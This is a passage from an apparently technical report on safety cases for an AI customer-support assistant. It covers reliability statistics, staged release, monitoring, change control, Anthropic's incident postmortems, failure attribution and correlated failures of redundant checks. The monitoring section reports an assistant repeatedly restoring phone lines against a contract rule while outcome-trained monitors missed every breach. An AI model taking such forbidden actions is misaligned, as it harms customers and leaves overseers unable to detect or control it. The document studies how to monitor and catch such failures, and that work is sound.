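Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change a person's beliefs. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants to give it the same chance of running for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, must already be almost that confident before the test begins. A developer's good record adds only limited support. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same reasoning gives the next an 11 in 12 chance of success.

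The phone company would run into this limit if it wanted at most one false promise in a million questions about emergency calls, because it would need about three million varied runs without a false promise. A provider's computers could produce the replies, but people could not read them all, so another model would have to judge them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides which outputs are correct. If the judging model does not recognise "you're all set" as a promise, another million runs will not reveal the problem.

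But few products need the reliability of a flight control system. Butler and Finelli's argument is about failure rates below one in ten million per hour, and they allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 months instead of a million years. Questions about emergency calls are somewhat similar. If customers ask ten a day, the company can test a year's worth in an afternoon, although judging the answers will take longer.

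At ten questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means three or four false promises a year, and 0.01% means one roughly every three years. Most would do no harm, because the customer never needs to make the call or the call connects anyway. The risk owner could reasonably accept one of these rates and reject the other, and testing can check both. British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, similarly did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a lower rate had to add separate protection. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a useful number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

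A company can also combine its test results with experience in use. Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer's initial belief by two numbers, *a* and *b*, whose ratio *a*/*b* is the expected failure rate. After *x* failures in a period *t*, the expected rate becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). Suppose earlier evidence justifies an expectation of one failure in 1,000 conversations, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000. After 9,000 live conversations without a failure, the expected rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and a single failure would double it. Somebody has to justify the starting numbers. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence in this way improves confidence, but not dramatically.

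### Staged release and monitoring

A company can gain experience in use only by exposing customers to a product whose failure rate it does not yet know well, but a staged release limits how many are exposed. The phone company might begin with staff approving every message, then open the assistant to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, with a pass mark for each stage. If 1% of conversations fail, the first 300 will produce about three failures, while an immediate release to 100,000 conversations a day would produce about 1,000 on the first day. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could face less strict requirements early in their operating life. They described this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, because technical evidence cannot settle it. Early customers bear more of the risk, and the phone company should probably tell them so.

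After release, the company can check a random sample of live conversations. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) gives a worked example with a chatbot that answers from a store of documents. An automated fact-checker examines 1,000 answers. The error rate rises from 2% to 5% over several weeks, probably because users have moved to topics that the documents cover poorly. The policy is to alert an engineer once the rate reaches 3% and to restore the previous version automatically once it exceeds 4%.

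The sample size limits how tight such thresholds can be. With a true rate of 2%, chance alone would push about one sample in fifty to 3% or more, so a team that sampled daily would get a false alarm roughly every seven weeks. Rare hazards are a bigger problem, because if one conversation in 2,000 concerns emergency calls, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. The phone company would do better to review every conversation it can identify as being about emergencies, but it would still miss the customer who only mentions a hiking trip.

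With incident triggers, a single event is enough to start an inquiry. It could be a complaint about a failed emergency call, a staff member's report, or an incident report from the model's provider, such as those Anthropic publishes. For H1, the company can generate its own trigger by having a program compare every line restored that day with the contract records. A trigger is useful only if the company has already decided how to respond, for example by suspending a tool, sending customers to the approved page, or returning to an earlier version.

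A monitor may also miss breaches because it was trained to detect something else. Huang trained a simple monitor to predict which telecom runs the benchmark would count as failures. It caught 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 H1 restorations. A monitor trained on those restorations caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, the monitor trained on outcomes also missed all 22 breaches, while one trained on the contract rule caught 20. A company that tracked only whether customers' problems were solved would see good figures while H1 continued.

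H4 may produce no signal for months. A customer who receives a false promise has no reason to complain until they need an ambulance, and even then may not connect the failed call with a chat months earlier. The company therefore has to look for false promises in the conversations themselves rather than wait for reports of harm.

### Which evidence survives a change

All these measurements describe one deployment. After part of it changes, a count of clean runs describes only the earlier version. Under Huang's accounting method, evidence from one deployment never counts toward another without a separate argument. For the support assistant, that argument is easy to make for some of the evidence and very hard for the rest.

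| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All counts of end-to-end runs; the H4 test; live error rates; the old version's system card | Review and tests of the gate; the audit of permissions; the check of contract records against signed contracts; retrieval tests, if retrieval uses a separate model |
| Edited prompt | All counts of end-to-end runs; the H4 test; live error rates | Everything that survives a new model version, plus the provider's evidence about the model |
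| Re-indexed document store | Retrieval tests; end-to-end runs and live error rates for questions answered from documents | All evidence about the gate, which reads the database; the H4 test, if the pages it supplied to the model are still current |
| New tool | The audit of permissions; the claim that the assistant has no other way to restore a line; part of the hazard analysis; all counts of end-to-end runs | Tests of the rule inside the gate; retrieval tests; the check of contract records |

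An edit to the instructions on top-ups also invalidates the H4 test, because the model reads the whole prompt and nobody can show that its other answers will stay the same. A new tool affects every conversation, even those that never use it, because its description goes into the prompt. It can also bypass the gate if it restores lines as a side effect.

The test questions remain usable after every change in the table, so the company can run the old and new versions on them and have reviewers read only the answers that differ in an important way. This takes little effort and can reveal that an edit has made something worse. It does not restore the old bound on failures, because both versions may share a fault that the questions do not expose.

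Fixes deserve the same suspicion as other changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Developers of ordinary software can at least inspect the few lines they changed, but an engineer who adds "never promise that a call will connect" to a prompt cannot trace what else the sentence will affect.

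Evidence can go out of date even when the company changes nothing. The users in Zhao's example moved to new topics, and a phone company's customers will ask different questions in the holiday season or after a network failure. A safety case should therefore give its measurements an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate them sooner.

### Continuous assurance

Repeating every test by hand after every edit would be slow, and products of this kind may change weekly. Zhao's framework automates the record-keeping. Its basic unit is a machine-readable record, which Zhao calls a formal safety assertion. The record names a property, describes it in words, and gives the measure used, the result, the test conditions, a link to the test logs and a hash. The hash is a short code computed from the tested file, and it changes if the file changes.

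The records form a graph that shows which claims depend on which. When a component changes, the system marks it, follows the links to everything that depends on it, and rechecks only that part of the graph. Results elsewhere stay valid. A claim can also require another claim to hold first. In Zhao's example, a score for the retrieval model counts only if the training logs show that its training finished properly. A release policy then uses the graph to block any version that does not meet the requirements.

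Zhao's framework also has rules for calculating new results from old ones. The chatbot begins with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the team adds 2,000 from a source that is 80% accurate. The system takes a weighted average and records 92% for the new store, without anyone checking the documents again. This is a fair estimate for a document chosen at random. But if the new documents describe this month's phone plans and 70% of customers ask about those, the documents used to answer questions are only about 85% accurate on average.

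The automatic rollback helps when the company's own update caused the problem. If errors have risen because users are asking about new topics, the previous version will probably do no better, so the response should depend on the cause.

An integrator cannot compute a hash of a rented model, because it never receives the file, so its record would depend on the provider's version name and on the provider using it honestly. The graph also has to contain every dependency. If the link from a tool's description to the H4 test is missing, the system will keep an outdated result when the description changes and report that everything is in order. Zhao calls the chatbot case a proof of concept and says the framework works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For matters such as ethical review, Zhao proposes a signed approval from an expert, which the release policy can require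 alongside the automatic results.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices face a legal version of this problem. In the United States, they must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that expects to retrain its software regularly could therefore have to apply repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance, together with the method for testing them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

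A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol specifies the data, the tests, the pass marks and the procedure for releasing each change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests will control the risks. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that a plan covers a change only if the manufacturer makes the change exactly as the plan describes.

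One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms and put the new version straight into use, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In another scenario, the manufacturer discovers that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer may not advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

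The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. A comparison with only the previous version could hide a slow decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, five updates could lower performance by five points without any of them failing the comparison.

The phone company does not need FDA's permission, but it could write a similar plan. The numbers here are illustrative.

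```
PLANNED CHANGE
Move to a newer dated version of the same provider's model.

Before releasing a new version, the team tests it on 3,000 questions about emergency calls, drawn from recent chats with different customers and kept hidden from anyone who edits the prompt. The version passes if no reply makes a false promise and the share of replies that advise another way to call for help is at most 1 percentage point below the share for the original release and for the current release. The team then releases it to 1% of customers for two weeks and reviews every conversation about emergency calls. If any step fails, the team records the result and keeps the current version.

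OUTSIDE THE PLAN
New tools, new countries, and advice on any other kind of emergency.
```

Fixing the pass marks in advance stops a company from lowering them after a disappointing result, but the company can still test new versions until one passes. A version that makes a false promise in 0.1% of replies has about a 5% chance of passing the test of 3,000 questions. If the company tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new questions for each. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

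Step 4 is harder to follow with a rented model. FDA expects a manufacturer not to implement a change that fails its tests, so the manufacturer must be able to keep the old version. The phone company can keep its old model only until the provider withdraws it. The company's plan needs another option for that date, such as a different provider's model that has already passed the tests, or the fixed menu and a hand-off to staff.

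The FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if an investigation finds that the cause, such as a broken test script, was unrelated to the planned change. To use this exception, the phone company would have to establish why a reply contained a false promise. The cause might be the new model, the prompt, the retrieved page or some combination of them.

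## Can a failure be attributed to one component?

If the model made the false promise because the retrieval step supplied the wrong page, the phone company should repair that step and make its tests harder. If the model had the right page in its prompt, the company should distrust the H4 test that the model passed. Evidence about components is useful in a safety case only if somebody can trace failures to components. Otherwise a single failure in use would cast doubt on every component, and the company would have no reason to choose one repair over another.

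Which component must control a hazard is a design choice made before release, but attributing a failure means establishing what happened in a particular run. Investigators often start with only a complaint.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such investigations. Both began when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and the trained model was not at fault in either case.

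Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers user complaints about response quality in August and early September 2025. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Some users presumably suspected deliberate cost-cutting, since Anthropic explicitly denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic investigated and found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

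One was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, their next message was likely to go to the same one, so some people had constant trouble while others noticed nothing.

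On 25 August Anthropic also deployed an incorrect setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The remaining bug was the hardest to understand. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the model's randomness was off, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. They didn't know that it had also been hiding a deeper fault. With some model configurations, and when requests were processed in groups of certain sizes, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely wrong ones.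 Whether this happened depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August to that day's load-balancing change. Specific examples from users helped the engineers isolate the bugs. For the deepest fault, they wrote a short program that reproduced the error and found that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

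An integrator could not have traced any of this. For the phone company, the routing software, the servers and the compiler are all part of one component, the model call, and the model's name had not changed. At most, the company could have noticed that its daily test questions were getting worse answers. It might then have tried the same model through another supplier, since the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud.

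*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic again found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. Anthropic could immediately rule out the API, through which other companies call its models, and the servers behind it. Three changes to the product built on top of the API had caused the problem.

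On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the product sometimes worked for so long that it seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they would rather wait for better answers. On 26 March Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The code should have done this once per session, but after the first time it deleted reasoning on every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

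That bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

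The last change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured each line's effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a drop of 3%, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

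Only the deletion bug was a fault in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic says even that one arose where the product's context management, the API and the reasoning feature meet. The lower default worked as its designers intended, but users disliked the trade-off. The length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a different edit to the prompt might also have removed the harm.

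In both incidents Anthropic found causes it could act on, but it had the source code, a dated list of changes and old versions to go back to. Users reported much the same thing both times, although the cause was in the servers in 2025 and in the product in 2026.

### Naming the agent and the step

Most research on automatic attribution concerns multi-agent systems, in which several model calls have different roles and pass messages to one another. One agent might search the web while another writes code. Each agent counts as a component here.

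Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 recorded runs. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) groups these into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.24 in the first round, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.88 after they refined the definitions. A language model then applied the labels at scale, and the dataset grew to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

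MAST gives engineers a shared vocabulary for failures, but a MAST label describes a whole run and does not identify the component that made it fail. Cemri and colleagues also found that verification failures are common in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

The Who&When benchmark, also from 2025, tests how well methods can trace a failed run to one agent and one step. Human experts labeled each of its 184 failed runs with the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of the runs and the right step in 14.2%.

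Results have improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which earlier steps each step took information from. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and consequences, and chooses the decisive one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films, and a second agent compared two rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the failure to the comparison, since the table included the film and the final step only repeated the count.

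Newer benchmarks don't need human judgement. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting one error. It includes only runs in which that error turned success into failure, so the correct label is known from the start (*ReCast*, 2026). *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested one method on both kinds of failure, including runs by the same multi-agent system, Magentic-One.

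| Method and test | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025, Who&When | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | Natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | Inserted | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One runs from Who&When | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |

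The same method found the right step in 81% of runs with inserted errors and 31% of runs that failed naturally. The two sets may differ in other ways, such as run length, but an inserted error is probably easier to spot because the rest of the run was sound. Inserting an error can also leave traces. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, a log field identified the inserted step until Guo and colleagues removed the field. The phone company's results on its own failures will probably be closer to those for natural failures.

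Even a perfect method could not score 100% on natural failures if the experts who supply the labels disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another might accept either order, so they would blame different steps. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at attribution than they are because they accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but experts can also disagree because one has misread a long log.

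Which component is blamed also depends on how blame is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 220 failed runs that uses a different rule from Who&When. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the benchmark attributes the failure to that component, because the system could still have recovered until then.

Suppose the support assistant's model proposes to restore a line whose contract has ended, and the gate reads the wrong date field and approves. The decisive step is the model's proposal under the Who&When rule, but the gate's approval under the rule that Chen and colleagues use. Both rules fit the facts, and more detail in the log would not show which is right. The second rule is more useful for a safety case here, because the argument for H1 relied on the gate and never assumed that the model's proposals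 would be correct.

### Retrieval or generation

When a product that answers questions from documents fails, the dispute is usually over whether to blame the retrieved page or the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) proposes checking whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. If it did, the model used the text badly; otherwise, the problem arose before the model read it.

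*Doctor-RAG* (2026) turns this into a sequence of questions. A diagnosing model first checks whether the answer is only in the wrong format. If not, it checks whether the evidence was sufficient. If it was, the diagnosis is a reasoning error. If it wasn't, the diagnosing model looks at the searches. A sensible search that didn't return the needed text points to the retriever, while a search for the wrong thing points to the reasoning of the model that wrote the query.

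Retrieval also has its own parts. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) separates four steps: splitting documents into chunks, searching for matching chunks, reranking them by relevance, and writing the answer. The phone company's search might find the right paragraph on roaming, but the reranker might then place it too low to reach the prompt. An engineer can check this if the log contains the list of chunks before and after reranking.

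These distinctions work well when only one component failed, but for H4 two may fail together. Suppose retrieval returns nothing about emergency calls abroad and the model promises that the call will connect. The sequence in *Doctor-RAG* leads to a retrieval error, but only because it checks whether the context was sufficient before checking whether the model should have declined. The model also broke the phone company's requirement for H4, which deliberately covers missing pages. Joren and colleagues found that the large models of 2024 answered well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not.

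Attribution becomes harder when a product searches several times, because a bad result affects the later searches. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inserted a known retrieval fault at one of three searches and let the agent continue. They then tested several methods of identifying the faulty search. One method looked for the earliest search whose results contained too little of the correct answer. It identified 91% of the faults at the first search and none at the second or third, because it selected the first search almost every time. A language model that read the log, and a method that repaired one search at a time, found between 25% and 48% of the later faults.

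Pothuru and colleagues also tried a subtler fault, changing one fact in an otherwise relevant document. When the fault was at the second search, the model reading the log was right in 49% of 51 failures and the repair method in 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. All these methods were given the correct answer to the question. The phone company would often not have it, so its results would probably be worse.

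### A replacement test

A company can replace a component and count the failures again instead of reading logs. In an invented example, 8% of the support assistant's answers from documents are wrong. A better retrieval step lowers the rate to 3%. With the old retrieval step and a new validator that holds back doubtful answers, the rate is 2%. With both changes, it is 1%.

The two changes together remove 7 percentage points of failures. How many of those belong to retrieval depends on which change comes first:

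| Order | Retrieval's share | Validator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 8 − 3 = 5 points | 3 − 1 = 2 points |
| Validator first | 2 − 1 = 1 point | 8 − 2 = 6 points |
| Average of the two orders | 3 points | 4 points |

Counting individual wrong answers explains the difference. Suppose the product gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong, neither change causes new failures, and the pair prevents only failures that one of them would have prevented alone. Better retrieval prevents 50 of the wrong answers, the validator prevents 60, and the pair prevents 70. Since 50 and 60 add up to 110, which is 40 more than 70, there must be 40 wrong answers that either change would have prevented alone. Only better retrieval prevents another 10, only the validator prevents another 20, and the last 10 remain even with both changes.

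The only failures in dispute are the 40 that needed both a poor retrieval result and the lack of a validator. Removing either condition would have prevented all 40, so whichever change the company makes first gets the credit for all of them.

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from a joint effort. It gives each change half of the 40, so retrieval gets 10 + 20 = 30 and the validator gets 20 + 20 = 40. These shares add up to the 7 points gained. Crediting each change as if it came first would give a total of 11 points, more than all the original failures, while crediting each as if it came last would give only 3.

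This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the equal split is a convention that no measurement of the product could confirm. The result also depends on which replacement the company used, since a still better retrieval step would get a larger share, and on which components it tested. If the company had also tried a better model, it would have had to divide the credit for some of the 70 prevented failures among three components.

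Two changes can also cause harm only when combined, as may have happened with the edits to the Claude Code prompt. Whichever edit came second would then get all the blame.

A company deciding what to do next has less need to know each component's share of the failures. If the validator is already in place, better retrieval would prevent one more failure per hundred answers, and the company can compare that benefit with the cost. The product's current state fixes the order in which improvements are counted, so the benefit of the next one has a single value. Measuring it may still be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,300 separate questions for each version. Testing every combination of old and new versions of five components would require 32 versions of the product.

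### Cause and responsibility

A court can decide who must pay for a failure without finding out what caused it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduction after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same site that listed the reduction as unavailable after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund.

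In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay 812 dollars, including 651 dollars in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that an airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

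Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The wrong sentence might have come from a script, an outdated document or a model, and the tribunal did not need to know which.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by relying on contract terms that it never produced. Still, the phone company should not expect to escape a claim over a false promise by showing that its provider's model wrote the promise. Finding the cause matters for other reasons. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt that the airline would update the chatbot, which required finding out where the wrong sentence came from. The phone company would also need evidence of the cause to recover money from a supplier under a contract.

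A company could therefore assign clear responsibility for a hazard in its safety case while admitting that it may not always be able to tell what caused a failure. Naming the retrieval team as owner of the emergency pages ensures that somebody will act, but it doesn't show that a particular false promise began in retrieval.

### The logs and experiments a product needs

An investigation depends first on what the product recorded. With the complete log, Chen and colleagues' method identified the right component in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. Those figures fell to 54% and 17% when they hid the components' inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer who could see only the outputs could not reliably find the cause.

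For the support assistant, a useful log would contain the following:

| Record for each reply | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The full prompt as sent, with the retrieved pages and their dates | Whether the model had the right information |
| The search query, and the results before and after reranking | Whether the search, the index or the ranking lost the right page |
| The model's output before any other code changed it | Whether the model or later code introduced the error |
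| Each check's decision and the record it read | Whether a gate applied a wrong rule or read wrong data |
| The product's version, settings and any experiments running | Whether the failures began with one of the company's own changes |
| The model's version, the supplier and the supplier's request number | Whether the provider can look for a fault on its side |

Such a log holds much private information, so it creates its own version of H3. The company has to limit who can read it, but Anthropic found that such limits slow investigations. One compromise is to open the full record of a conversation only after a complaint or an alarm about that conversation.

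Even a complete log may fit several explanations of a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. They propose that investigators restore the product to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and resume the run. Chen and colleagues found that rerunning parts of their systems modestly raised accuracy at identifying the responsible step, from 30% to 33%.

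Restoring the product exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from copies of each state. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed these differences. The saved states had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched. The experiment does not show how often such differences would mislead an investigator, because it used a fixed program in place of a language model and the final outcomes were the same throughout.

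With a rented model, the phone company will usually be unable to repeat a run exactly. It can instead repeat the reply many times under each condition and compare the rates. Suppose a customer abroad asked about emergency calls, retrieval returned the page on the home network, and the model made a false promise. The team restores the conversation to the point just before that reply and generates 100 replies under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

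| Page in the prompt | Instructions | False promises in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Home network, as in the original chat | Original | 40 |
| Calls from abroad | Original | 2 |
| Home network | Original plus a rule against promises | 3 |
| Calls from abroad | Original plus a rule against promises | 0 |

The first row is a control. If the unchanged conversation had produced no false promises in 100 attempts, either the failure was rare or the team had failed to restore something that mattered, and the other rows would mean little. It produced 40, so the team can conclude that the wrong page contributed to the failure, and that the model could avoid it with that page if given better instructions. Neither component is the sole cause, but the team now knows two repairs that work in this conversation. It should try both on a sample of other conversations before relying on either, since even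 in this conversation 100 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

To investigate H1, the team has to recreate the state of the billing system as well as the text of the prompt. If the assistant has already restored the line, putting a corrected contract record into the prompt would create a conflict with the billing system that didn't exist in the original run. The team has to go back to a point before the assistant restored the line, and it needs a copy of the billing system so that tests don't affect customers.

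The team should also run these experiments soon after the failure, because it can't produce the first row of the table once the provider withdraws that version of the model.

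## Do the checks fail when the model fails?

Suppose the phone company responds to the false promise by adding a second language model that checks every reply before the customer sees it. If the second model also reads the wrong page that helped cause the false promise, it will probably miss the error.

Extra layers are attractive because multiplying their failure rates gives a much lower rate, but multiplying is valid only if the second model does as well on the conversations where the first has failed as on the others. Say the first model makes a false promise in 1% of conversations about emergency calls, and the second misjudges 1% of replies when the company tests it separately. If that condition holds, both fail in one conversation in 10,000.

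It usually does worse there, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 90% of customers ask about emergency calls plainly and 10% only hint. Each model fails on 0.1% of the plain questions and 9.1% of the hints, which is 1% overall. Even if the models' failures are independent within each group, the rate at which both fail is much higher than the product suggests:

```
Plain questions:  0.9 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000009
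Hints:            0.1 × 0.091 × 0.091 = 0.0008281
Total:                                  0.000829, or about 0.083%
```

That is eight times the 0.01% from simple multiplication. In 91% of the first model's failures, the customer was hinting, so most of the failures left for the second model to catch involve hints.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula for the chance that both components fail on a random demand (an occasion when the product needs them). That chance is their failure rates multiplied together, plus the covariance of their difficulty functions, which give each component's chance of failing on each kind of demand. The covariance is positive if the same kinds of demand tend to be hard for both components, and testing the components separately cannot reveal it.

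### Programs written separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. The versions would run side by side, and a majority vote would decide the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

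Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

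Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Drawing programmers from two universities did not help, since the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both. The programmers also reported difficulty with much the same parts of the problem.

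Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and did not mean that voting never works. When supporters of the method objected, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only the hypothesis that failures are statistically independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

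Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes such an outlier. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting thus removed most of the faults found in only one program but left the shared ones.

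A broader study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covers twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%.

### A check that may be perfect

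Littlewood and Rushby showed that one system's failure rate can legitimately be multiplied by the probability that a second system contains a fault, rather than by the second system's failure rate. Their work grew out of the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults, but the backup is hard-wired and simple enough that the claim might be plausible.

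The same reasoning applies to H1. A demand here is a request to restore a line whose contract has ended, and the product fails only if the model proposes the restoration and the gate allows it. Let *p*A be the probability that the model fails on a random demand. Let *p*B be the probability that the gate is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

```
P(the product fails)
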